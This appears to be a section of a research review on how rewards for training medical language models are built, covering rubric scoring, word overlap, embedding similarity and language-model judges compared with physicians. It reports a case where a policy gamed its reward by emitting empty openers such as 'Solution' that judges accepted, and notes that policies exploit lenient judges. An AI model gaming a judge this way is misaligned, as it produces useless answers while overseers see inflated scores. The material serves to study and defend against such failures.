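A verdict of "not met" can mean that the reply left something out or that it got it wrong. HealthBench deals with this through negative criteria, which require the writer to foresee the mistake. Zhu and colleagues write only positive criteria and have the judge mark each one as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1). The reward is the average of these scores, minus a penalty for very long replies.

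The table applies both kinds of scoring to the three positive criteria of the warfarin rubric, with equal weights.

| Reply | Usual dose only | Inform the clinic | Bleeding risk | Met / not met | Three-state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | correct | correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | correct | missing | missing | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| C | missing | correct | correct | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| D | wrong | correct | missing | 0.33 | 0.00 |

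With two options, Reply D, which recommends a double dose, ties with Reply B, which gives the right dose. The third option separates them without anyone having to predict the double dose. Equal weights are still a weakness, because Reply D loses no more for its dangerous advice than it gains for mentioning the clinic, and Reply C scores higher than Reply B without answering the question.

Ties become more common as the policy improves. In the first pass through the data, 2.8% of groups had eight identical rewards, and by the third pass 7.7% did, mostly because every reply had a perfect score. To learn from these tied groups, Zhu and colleagues split the eight replies into four pairs and ask a judge which reply in each pair is better. They ask twice, reversing the order the second time. If the judge picks the same reply both times, that reply gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1.

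The judge found a consistent winner in only 120 of 3,388 pairs. In one of those 120, both replies had perfect scores on a radiation-dose calculation whose correct answer was 2.14, although one reply had converted the units wrongly and got 7,690. A criterion required 2.14, so the tie came from a mistake by the first judge, not a gap in the rubric.

### Comparing methods under one judge

Scores from different graders are not comparable. Wang and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before further training, scores 7.0 on HealthBench-Hard under GPT-4.1 and 24.4 under more permissive grading. That gap is larger than most differences between training methods. Every score below comes from GPT-4.1, and every policy started as Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

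| Criteria and scoring | Training questions | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ORBIT | 2,082 | 27.5 |
| ORBIT | about 8,000 | 33.6 |
| ORBIT | about 28,000 | 37.3 |
| One model's criteria (three separate runs) | 5,166 | 23.56 to 26.02 |
| ConRub-Med, agreed criteria only | 5,166 | 32.71 |
| ConRub-Med, with three-state scoring | 5,166 | 36.40 |
| ConRub-Med, with tie-breaking as well | 5,166 | 38.98 |

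The full ConRub-Med method beats ORBIT's best result with less than a fifth of the questions. But with the agreed criteria alone, it scores 32.71, close to the 33.6 that ORBIT reaches with 8,000 questions, so much of the lead comes from how the verdicts are scored. The two projects also used different questions and training judges.

Using criteria that several models agreed on gave scores at least 6.7 points higher than using any single model's criteria. DeepSeek had also reviewed the agreed criteria, so agreement may not explain the whole gain. The gain was much smaller across six medical benchmarks, where the average score was 49.26 with the agreed criteria and 48.93 with the best single model's criteria.

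Zhu and colleagues trained each variant only once, which makes some results hard to interpret. Tie-breaking affected only 90 of 15,456 groups, yet the score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, rose from 44.36 to 74.68 (the untrained model scored 87.25). Part of that increase may be ordinary variation between training runs.

### What physicians add

Lyu and colleagues provide the most direct test, which starts from physicians' preferences. They collected 7,034 medical questions that people had asked chatbots, each with two replies, and had three physicians choose the better one. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs. The original preference labels mostly reflect ordinary users' choices, and individual physicians matched them only 60% to 64% of the time. Criteria based on users' choices would therefore often have rewarded a different reply from the one a physician chose.

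GPT-5.1 then read both replies and the physicians' majority choice, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria. One physician revised the draft and another audited it, and they repeated this until both agreed. Three quarters of the rubrics needed one round. The work took the 111 physicians 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per question. In that time, physicians had to make three preference choices, revise the draft and audit it, which leaves little time to examine 20 criteria closely.

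Lyu and colleagues also worked with physicians to condense the finished rubrics into 119 reusable principles, organised by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. One principle for possible emergencies is to use calm language and give next steps in order. For a new question, GPT-5.1 selects the relevant principles and turns them into specific criteria. Unlike Health-SCORE's general criteria, the principles are never given directly to the judge.

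The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct after training on the same 7,034 questions with each kind of criteria. The last two columns come from LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark.

| Criteria | HealthBench-Hard | HealthBench, all | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
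| Physician-edited | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| From principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |

On HealthBench-Hard, the unedited drafts gained 16.0 points and the edited criteria gained 17.7. Editing helped more on the full HealthBench and on medical reasoning, while the drafts did better on safety and ethics. GPT-5.1 was given the physicians' preferred replies when it wrote the drafts, so this comparison measures only the value of the editing. Lyu and colleagues do not report a run with drafts based on the users' choices, which would show how much the physicians' preferences contributed.

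Models' omissions seem to concern the person asking more than the medical facts. When Chen and colleagues removed the step that extracts what the user's message calls for, coverage of the physicians' requirements fell by 14.6 points, compared with 0.4 when they removed the step that breaks the evidence into separate medical facts. Three of the four headings for the ClinAlign principles (urgency, uncertainty and expertise) also describe the patient's situation.

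Physicians do not have to make that judgement for every question. Lyu and colleagues used the principles to generate criteria for another 16,872 questions, without physicians editing the new rubrics, and the HealthBench-Hard score rose from 24.4 to 27.2.

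## How a language model judges whether two answers mean the same

A policy can meet the criterion "Tells the patient to take only tonight's usual dose" with hundreds of different wordings, such as "just your normal tablet, nothing extra", and whatever computes the reward has to recognise all of them. The same problem arises when the reward depends on a reference answer, a single answer that the trainer treats as correct. Some methods compare the words of the two texts, or numbers computed from them, which takes little compute. Asking a language model whether the two texts mean the same takes more.

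### Counting shared words

Word-overlap F1 combines precision, the share of the candidate answer's words that also appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the candidate.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

"Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing but share no words, so their F1 is 0. "Type 1 diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes" share two of their three words, so their precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67, even though the diseases have different causes and treatments. A policy trained on this reward would get a higher reward for naming the wrong type of diabetes than for using a correct synonym for a heart attack.

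In *HIVMedQA*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2025) tested how well word overlap recognises answers with the same meaning, using open questions about HIV care. They had GPT-4o reword the reference answers without changing the meaning, so a good measure should give the new versions nearly full marks. The reworded answers averaged 0.47 on word overlap. Counting synonyms from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, raised the average to 0.49, and a synonym list written by GPT-4o raised it to 0.50. With the GPT-4o list and every word reduced to its basic form, so that "diagnosed" matches "diagnosing", the average reached 0.53.

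Answers from real models get much lower word-overlap scores because they include explanations. For one patient with chronic diarrhoea, the reference answer was "Cryptosporidium parvum is the most likely causal organism." Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer named Cryptosporidium and cited the symptoms and stool test that pointed to it, but scored only 0.15. Word overlap also failed to separate good models from bad ones. Llama 3.2-1B, a tiny model, averaged 0.15, and the medical model Med42-70B averaged 0.14. Llama had advised taking HIV drugs less often as the amount of virus rises. A GPT-4o judge gave Llama 2.13 out of 5 for medical knowledge and Med42 3.90.

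A wrong answer can score higher than a right one on word overlap. Buskila (2026), in *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, describes a question about the genetic causes of hereditary multiple osteochondromas, a disease of benign bone growths. GPT-4.1-nano named the right genes, EXT1 and EXT2. MedGemma, a small medical model, named the wrong gene, GNAS, but shared more generic phrases with the reference and had the higher word overlap, 0.27 to 0.25. A judge gave GPT-4.1-nano 0.92 and MedGemma 0.

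Word overlap can work as a training reward when the right answers are short. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, used it to train a model to give every valid answer to an ambiguous question about a passage. They chose it because it is much faster than a judge, although it gives "the early Polish state" no credit when the reference is "Poland". When a judge scored the results, the trained model gave all the valid answers to 61.0% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 20.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. Because this training compares replies to the same question, a crude measure can be good enough if it ranks them correctly. Word overlap is less likely to rank replies to patients correctly, because they are longer and can give the same advice in very different words.

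### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. The network is trained to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. A formula, usually the cosine of the angle between two lists, measures how close they are. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can therefore score high without sharing a word.

The embeddings of "type 1 diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes" can also score as similar, because the two phrases belong to the same topic. An embedding summarises a whole text, so it can blur the one word that decides whether a medical answer is right, such as "not", "left" or a number. Unrelated texts can also score fairly high, which leaves only a narrow range of scores for separating good answers from bad ones. Buskila used BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words, on five models' answers to 50 consumer health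 questions. The models' averages ranged only from 0.843 to 0.848, while a judge's averages for the same models ranged from 0.45 to 0.73.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested how well word overlap and embedding similarity predict a judge's verdicts. They removed the choices from multiple-choice medical questions, collected 30,912 free-text answers from 12 models, and had Claude Sonnet 5 compare each answer with the answer key. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected answer, the accepted answer has the higher word overlap 83.5% of the time and the higher embedding similarity 87.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

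Those references averaged 3.4 words. In another part of the study, the models saw only the answer choices and tried to reconstruct the question, and the judge decided whether the result matched the original. The original questions averaged 82 words, and the two figures fell to 63.1% for word overlap and 73.4% for embeddings. The task differed as well as the length, but the drop suggests that neither measure can replace a judge for text as long as a typical reply to a patient.

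### What the judge reads and returns

A judge that checks answers against a reference usually works in four steps:

1. A program extracts the policy's final answer and puts it into a prompt with the question and the reference answer.
2. An instruction in the prompt tells the judge what counts as a match.
3. The judge returns a verdict, such as "yes" or "no".
4. The program turns the verdict into a reward, typically 1 or 0.

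*HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) describes an early medical system of this kind. Its developers turned difficult exam questions into 40,000 open-ended problems, each with one checkable answer, and used GPT-4o to check the model's answers. At first the verdicts guided a search. When GPT-4o rejected an answer, the model tried another strategy, such as backtracking, and the reasoning that led to accepted answers became training examples. The verdicts then served as the reward in reinforcement learning. Checking answers this way let the developers train the model on medical questions without showing it the answer choices, which a policy can use to guess.

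GPT-4o's prompt contained the response and the reference answer but not the question, and asked for "True" if the response was correct. Later prompts define a match more carefully. *MedUPS* (Ben Shoham, Perets et al., 2026) trains models to predict the next step in a patient's care. Its judge prompt allows different phrasing and synonyms but requires the same action, test, drug, finding or diagnosis.

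A judge may be unable to compare two answers fairly without seeing the question. "None" and "no disease" mean the same thing in answer to "What abnormality does the scan show?", but not in answer to "What treatment did the patient receive?" Judges are also more lenient without the reference. When Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues left it out, GPT-4o's scores rose by an average of 0.73 on a scale that goes up to 5, presumably because the judge missed errors that the reference would have exposed.

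When given the reference answer, GPT-4o scored the reworded HIV answers between 4.71 and 5.00 on its five scales, while word overlap gave them only 0.53. GPT-4o had also written the rewordings, and the team had chosen the version of the judge's prompt that scored them highest. The result shows that a judge can recognize the same meaning in different words, but it is little evidence of how often the judge is right about answers that weren't used to choose its prompt.

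### Same meaning or criterion met

Two answers mean the same thing if each implies the other. To meet a rubric criterion, a reply only needs to imply what the criterion states, and it may say more. The table compares the two tests on short example answers.

| Difference | Reference | Candidate | Word overlap | Equivalent? | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | do not double the dose | double the dose | 0.75 | no | "Advises against doubling the dose": not met |
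| Dose | 5 mg daily | 50 mg daily | 0.67 | no | "Gives a dose of 5 mg daily": not met |
| Unit | 500 mg | 0.5 g | 0 | yes | "Gives a dose of 500 mg": met |
| Less detail | Cryptosporidium parvum | Cryptosporidium | 0.67 | no | "Names the species": not met |
| More detail | Cryptosporidium parvum | Cryptosporidium parvum, from contaminated water | 0.57 | no | "Names the species": met |
| Valid alternative | ultrasound | MRI | 0 | no | "Orders imaging of the lump": met |

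Both tests reject an answer with a missing "not" or a tenfold dose, even though word overlap rates such answers highly, and both accept a change of unit. They differ on extra detail, because strict equivalence rejects a candidate that adds a correct fact. That would be a poor rule for replies to patients, since it would train the policy to leave out anything that isn't in the reference.

In practice, judges apply a looser rule. In one MedUPS case, the question was how to continue a patient's blood-thinning treatment. The case report said that "Heparin was changed to warfarin and the patient was discharged from hospital." The model's answer was to resume warfarin, with a note on why newer drugs are unsafe with mechanical heart valves. The answer doesn't mention the discharge and the report doesn't mention the valves, so neither text implies the other, but the judge accepted it. It apparently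 compared only the parts that answer the question. This is sensible, but it leaves the judge to decide how much detail the question requires. Some judges would accept "Cryptosporidium" without the species and others would not. (Trained policies also exploit judges that accept a related concept in place of the required one.)

The hardest case is a correct answer that is missing from the reference. The ultrasound and MRI in the table come from another MedUPS case, of a patient with a painless lump beside the knee. The model proposed an MRI, but the doctors did an ultrasound first and the MRI later, so the judge marked the model wrong. A criterion can avoid this only if its writer thinks of the alternatives, since "Orders an ultrasound" would have failed the model too.

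Scoring against a narrow reference answer can also penalise caution. Buskila's questions include "Can alprazolam lower blood pressure?" The reference answer is that this anxiety drug works as well as captopril, a blood pressure drug, in emergency patients with very high readings. Gemma 3 4B answered yes and received an average score of 0.83. GPT-4.1-nano answered that alprazolam is not normally a treatment for high blood pressure, which is sound advice for someone asking at home, and received an average of 0.04. If these scores were used as a reward, a policy would learn to leave out the warning.

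### How often the verdicts are right

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed check of an equivalence judge. The researchers studied models that answer questions about medical images and used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to decide whether each answer matched the reference. Qwen3-4B agreed with the larger Qwen3-30B on 94.8% of 500 answers and with GPT-5 on 92.2%.

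These figures overstate how well the judges agree, because most of the answers were easy to reject. The paper's breakdown of the disagreements implies that GPT-5 rejected 455 of the 500 answers, so a judge that always said "no" would have agreed with GPT-5 91% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect agreement. It works out to about 0.80 between the two Qwen models and 0.60 between Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.

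A human expert then labeled 125 of the answers: all 35 that the three judges accepted, all 55 on which they disagreed, and 35 of the 410 that they all rejected.

| Judge | Acceptances that were wrong | Correct answers it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6 of 64 | 58 of 77 |
| Qwen3-30B | 12 of 86 | 74 of 77 |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 45 | 43 of 77 |

The sample includes every answer that any judge accepted, so the first column covers all 500. The second column may be too favorable, since the expert didn't see 375 of the rejected answers and some of those may have been correct.

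The judges differed mainly in strictness. GPT-5 rarely accepted a wrong answer but rejected 34 correct ones, including "no disease" where the reference was "none". Byun and colleagues preferred a strict judge to a lenient one because wrong acceptances inflate a model's measured accuracy. In training, though, wrong rejections also do harm. If two replies in a GRPO group are both correct but the judge accepts only the one worded like the reference, training pushes the policy away from the other.

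Nananukul and Kejriwal report better results for Claude Sonnet 5. A reviewer checked 50 of its verdicts, half of them acceptances, agreed with 49, and neither agreed nor disagreed with the other. The judge also accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct choice word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one. However, the reviewer was a veterinarian, and seeing the judge's verdict and reasons before deciding made agreement more likely. The 50 answers were also a random sample, while the judges had disputed nearly half of the answers that Byun's expert labeled.

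A judge model may also score the same answer differently each time. Buskila had an open 20-billion-parameter model score answers from 0 to 1, then repeated the scoring five times on a small sample. Test-retest reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers, was 0.94 on one set of questions and 0.69 on a set about medicines. At 0.69, nearly a third of the variation was noise from the judge. By the standard formula, averaging five scores would raise the reliability to about 0.92 but take five times as much computation.

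The noise could matter more in GRPO than in Buskila's sample, which mixed different questions and models and so probably contained answers that varied widely in quality. The replies in a GRPO group all come from one policy and answer one question, so the real differences between them are likely to be smaller, and noise is likely to make up a larger share of what the policy learns from. Even a highly reliable judge can give the same wrong score every time.

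### Answers with nothing in them

Some judges mark responses correct even when they contain no answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", fewer than 30 tokens long. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct even though it had the reference answer.

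The team then gave a range of judges ten empty answers: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six opening words or phrases, some in other languages. The table shows how often the judges accepted them on a set of questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Average of the ten | Most successful of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
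| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained to check answers) | 4.6% | 26.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Using a larger model did not prevent errors, and Qwen2.5-72B did far worse than the 7B version. Even with special training, General-Verifier accepted a blank space as correct on 66.8% of problems in a mathematics set. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help.

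Removing the question from the prompt helped considerably, perhaps because a judge that sees a question next to its correct answer can approve that pair and ignore the candidate. But the judge needs the question in cases like "none" and "no disease". It is also hard to say whether HuatuoGPT-o1's training was at risk, because its checker, GPT-4o, accepted "Thought process:" 28.9% of the time in this test, but the prompt used in training left the question out.

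Zhao and colleagues also trained a more robust checker. They started with 160,000 answers that Qwen2.5-72B had labeled as right or wrong. They then added 20,000 opening sentences from GPT-4o-mini solutions, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode", all labeled wrong. The resulting 7B checker accepted none of the ten empty answers on the questions in the table, and it still agreed closely with human verdicts on ordinary answers (kappa 0.90). A 32B version was a little weaker on a second set of questions, where it accepted a lone comma 5.1% of the time.

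The test sets covered mathematics and general subjects, and none was specifically medical. HIVMedQA provides a little medical evidence. In that study, Med42-70B sometimes returned nothing, and GPT-4o gave some of those blanks a 0 or 1 out of 5. A program can easily filter out blanks and punctuation before they reach the judge, but a word like "Solution" is harder to exclude with a fixed rule.

### MedUPS: a reward with partial credit

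A yes-or-no verdict treats a nearly correct answer like a useless one. Ben Shoham and colleagues give partial credit instead. They split published reports of unusual cases into chunks in order of time. The policy reads the beginning of a case and a question about what comes next, and the following chunk supplies the reference. The judge, DeepSeek-Chat, scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 on four criteria:

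- **Correct:** it matches the action, test, finding or diagnosis in the report.
- **Specific:** it is as detailed as the report, neither vaguer nor more precise.
- **Grounded:** the visible part of the case supports it, and it invents no findings.
- **Complete:** it leaves out no essential part of the reference.

reward = (3 × correct + specific + 2 × grounded + complete) ÷ 14

The weights add up to 7 and the top score is 2, so a perfect answer earns 14 ÷ 14 = 1. The table applies the formula to three possible answers in the warfarin case, with illustrative scores.

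| Answer | Correct | Specific | Grounded | Complete | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change heparin to warfarin | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14/14 = 1.00 |
| Restart a blood thinner by mouth | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8/14 = 0.57 |
| Change heparin to apixaban | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5/14 = 0.36 |

Apixaban is one of the newer drugs that are unsafe with a mechanical valve, but the answer still earns 0.36 for being specific and partly grounded. Correctness accounts for only 6 of the 14 points, so a completely wrong answer could earn as much as 0.57. Unlike Doctor-R1's reward, this one has no veto. If every other answer in the group scored lower, training would make the apixaban answer more likely. But partial credit lets the policy learn from a group in which no answer is fully correct. Ben Shoham and colleagues chose the weights in advance and did not test others.

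They also store the judge's scores and reuse them for identical answers. This prevents random variation in the reward, but a mistaken score then applies to every copy of an answer.

A stricter yes-or-no equivalence judge scored the results on 500 decisions. GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B from 55.2% to 66.7%, while fine-tuning on the same questions with written-out answers raised it to 59.6%. On the smallest of the three trained models, fine-tuning did better, reaching 50.0% compared with 44.4% for GRPO.

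DeepSeek-Chat supplied both the training reward and the test verdicts, so part of the gain could come from learning to produce answers that this judge accepts. Other judges therefore rescored the best model's 500 answers. Claude Opus 5 agreed with DeepSeek on 85% of them (kappa 0.65), and two versions of GPT-5.6 agreed on 79% and 77% (kappa 0.56 and 0.53). One GPT-5.6 version rejected 75 answers that DeepSeek had accepted and accepted 29 that DeepSeek had rejected, which lowered the model's accuracy from 67.2% to 58.0%. This 9.2-point drop is larger than the model's 5.8-point lead over GPT-5.6, so the ranking of the two could depend on the judge. The other judges did not score the untrained model, so the size of the training gain under a different judge is unknown.

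Many of the disagreements probably come from the references. A language model sorted the best model's failures by cause and found real clinical errors in only 2.0% of all decisions. It found none in questions about what to do next, where about three quarters of the failures were disagreements over which of several reasonable steps came first, as with the MRI of the knee. No clinician checked the sorting, and the 2.0% is a minimum because the model had instructions not to call a failure clinical when in doubt.

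If the analysis is roughly right, an equivalence reward on such questions partly trains the policy to guess what one team of doctors happened to do. Ben Shoham and colleagues propose reference answers that list several acceptable next steps. They also say the most urgent missing test is to have clinicians judge a separate sample, since they compared language models only with each other.

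## How far judges agree with physicians

HealthBench includes physicians' verdicts, which MedUPS lacks, so a developer can check any judge against them. But the percentage of matching verdicts can make a poor judge look good. The physicians marked "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time.

### Raw agreement, kappa and macro-F1

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the physician match. A judge that always returned "met" would reach 77% on HealthBench.

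Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, has this formula:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often the physician and the judge each pick "met". If the physician picks it in 77% of verdicts and the judge in 80%, then even a judge who was guessing would agree with the physician on "met" 61.6% of the time (0.77 × 0.80) and on "not met" 4.6% of the time (0.23 × 0.20), for a total chance agreement of 66.2%.

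Macro-F1 applies the F1 formula used for word overlap to verdicts. For "met", precision is the fraction of the judge's "met" verdicts that the physician agrees with, and recall is the fraction of the physician's "met" verdicts that the judge agrees with. The same calculation for "not met" gives a second F1, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Because both count equally, a judge can't make up for missing most of the "not met" cases by getting the more common "met" cases right.

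The table compares three imaginary judges on 100 verdicts, 77 of which a physician marked "met".

| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns "met" | 77% | 0 | 0.44 |
| Returns "met" at random, 77% of the time | 65% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Matches 70 of the 77 "met" and 13 of the 23 "not met" | 83% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The judge that reads the replies scores only 6 points higher on raw agreement than the one that always returns "met", but it scores much higher on the other measures. The table shows that guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 0.5, so a score of 0.7 is only about 0.2 above chance.

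When replies meet nearly every criterion, chance agreement is so high that a few errors can lower kappa sharply. Gumus therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less agreement by chance. But AC1 can overstate agreement. On the 100 verdicts above, a judge that always returns "met" gets an AC1 of 0.71, close to the third judge's 0.74.

### HealthBench's grader beside the physicians

GPT-4.1, HealthBench's official grader, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. Its macro-F1 against physicians is 0.709. Borgohain and Mariathas put the macro-F1 between physicians at 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. The physicians' overall rate of disagreement implies a macro-F1 of about 0.69 for a typical pair.

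Newer models don't seem to do much better. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) took the majority verdict of five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on a sample of these replies. The majority verdict scored 0.681, even though they left out replies on which the physicians tied. They ran the judges with little or no reasoning, which may have lowered the score. With the official grader's instructions, the same five judges scored only 0.619.

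All these figures concern the 34 consensus criteria. HealthBench has no physician verdicts to check a judge against on the more than 48,000 other criteria, which include those that name a particular dose or warning sign.

### Where physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed all 60,896 physician verdicts, which cover 29,511 cases. A case is one criterion applied to one reply. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, usually one against one, since nearly all cases had just two graders.

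Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in the verdicts, which means that few physicians are consistently strict or lenient. Excluding the votes of the seven most extreme physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria explained 15.8% of the variation, and neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%.

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret this remainder as noise in the physicians' judgement, which overstates the noise. Their calculation has no term for the reply, so the remainder also includes variation between replies that meet a criterion and replies that don't. Judging by how often the physicians disagreed, roughly 70% of the remainder comes from physicians reaching different verdicts on the same reply.

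Very little predicts when physicians will disagree with each other. The rate of disagreement did not differ reliably between any two medical specialties. Physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria worded as value judgements than on factual ones. A classifier that used embeddings of the conversation, reply and criterion predicted disagreement no better than chance.

The clearest pattern involves uncertainty. Physicians had separately labeled some of the conversations by whether they contained uncertainty and, if so, what kind.

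| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information raises the odds that physicians disagree by a factor of 2.55, while medical ambiguity makes no detectable difference. In the warfarin question, for example, the patient doesn't say why they take the drug or whether they have missed other doses. One physician may assume the patient is stable and accept a short reply, while another may consider that the patient could have a mechanical heart valve and fail the same reply for not asking about these details. When the medical evidence itself is unsettled, physicians can still agree that a good reply should say so.

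Adding the missing details to conversations would probably reduce disagreement only slightly, since the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. It would also make the conversations less realistic. Real patients leave details out, and a policy needs to learn when to ask for them.

Some of the disagreement may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. The HealthBench physicians didn't grade the same case twice, so the data can't show how often they would disagree with their own earlier verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

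### Whether matching physicians is enough for a reward

A judge as reliable as a physician is arguably good enough. If two physicians disagree on a fifth of verdicts, no judge can agree with both on every verdict. Random errors also matter less over a long training run, since a reply that loses points by chance in one group may gain them in another.

Judges with the same level of agreement can make different kinds of error. HealthBench's verdicts come from 186 physicians, whose individual habits partly cancel out. In training, one judge usually gives all the verdicts, so there are no other judges to offset its habits.

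Average agreement also includes many easy cases. Physicians mostly agree on replies that are clearly good or clearly bad and split on borderline ones. Late in training, every reply in a GRPO group may give the right warfarin dose, so the advantage depends on whether "mention it to someone at your next check-up" counts as telling the patient to inform the clinic. Physicians are least reliable on such verdicts, and a judge's overall macro-F1 is a poor measure of how it handles them.

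*JHealthBench-L* is a stricter test. Two physicians independently graded a reply to each of 77 Japanese consultations, and a group that included physicians then settled their differences to produce 997 agreed verdicts. Most of the criteria are specific to one consultation, unlike HealthBench's consensus criteria. Nine judge set-ups had balanced F1 scores between 0.795 and 0.851 against the agreed verdicts, compared with 0.756 for the two physicians against each other.

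The best judge, Qwen3.8-27B, is about as reliable as one physician, which is a good result for an open model small enough to run cheaply. It had a kappa of 0.70 with the agreed verdicts, while the physicians had a kappa of 0.51 with each other. This gap doesn't mean that the judge is better than a physician, because errors by either physician lower their agreement with each other. If their errors were independent, each physician would have a kappa of about 0.71 (the square root of 0.51) with the correct verdicts.

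Its verdicts aren't perfectly stable, however. When the same model graded identical replies against identical criteria again, 7.3% of its verdicts changed.

### Strict and lenient judges

Two judges can agree with physicians equally often and still produce different scores, because one passes too much and the other too little. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, ran into this while building an offline assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Before using a language model to grade the assistant, Ren compared five candidates with 6,853 physician verdicts. (The verdicts seem to come from HealthBench's physicians, not from clinicians in Zanzibar.)

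The table covers the cases where the physicians agreed with one another, and they marked 85% of these cases "met". The macro-F1 column follows from Ren's other figures.

| Judge | Raw agreement | Share of "met" matched | Share of "not met" matched | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 0.46 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 0.74 |
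| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 0.64 |

Llama-4 Maverick has the highest raw agreement with physicians, but it passes more than half of what they failed. GPT-5 catches far more of those failures than any other candidate, yet its raw agreement is lower than that of a judge that never reads the reply. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b because its overall rate of "met" verdicts was closest to the physicians', at 3.8 points below theirs, compared with almost 19 points below for GPT-5.

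Selecting by macro-F1 would have meant choosing one of the lenient models, so the best judge depends on which mistakes matter most. A judge as strict as GPT-5 gives no credit for nearly a third of what physicians accept.

Judges were also stricter than physicians on real consultations in China. In *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), three judges and a panel of physicians applied the same rubrics to Claude Opus 4.7's replies in 200 cases from an online hospital. The physicians gave an average score of 59.5%, while Kimi-K2.5 gave 52.7%, Gemini 3 Pro 52.0% and GPT-5 49.3%.

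The three judges gave similar results, which Zhou and colleagues take as evidence that the choice of judge hardly matters. The results also show that judges can agree with one another and all err in the same direction. Most of the gap between judges and physicians came from criteria for desirable content, which the physicians credited more readily. The AC1 between each judge and the physicians was 0.81 to 0.83, but AC1 can be high even for a judge that cannot tell whether a criterion is met, if one verdict is much more common than the other.

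A judge's severity also affects how far its errors add up within a reply, because errors in the same direction accumulate instead of partly cancelling. In *JHealthBench-L*, Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B had almost the same balanced F1 (0.850 and 0.851), but Opus's score for a whole reply was off by 0.187 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen's by 0.144. GPT-6.1-Sol was off by 0.261, more than the 0.235 by which the two physicians' scores differed. Severity may explain the difference between Opus and Qwen, but the results don't show whether any of the three judges was too strict or too lenient.

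The choice of judge can substantially change a finished model's measured win rate. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained open medical models and compared their answers with those of Google's MedGemma-27B on 516 difficult cases written by clinicians. Their largest model lost to MedGemma under both judges, with a win rate of 41.4% when Gemma-4-31B was the judge and 28.9% when Qwen3.8-27B was.

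Of the judges in that study, Gemma-4-31B agreed most closely with clinicians, with a kappa of 0.58 on pairs of answers where the clinicians were unanimous. On safety alone, its kappa was 0.31, about the same as the clinicians' agreement with one another. Excluding pairs on which the clinicians disagreed makes the test easier, so agreement on typical pairs is probably lower.

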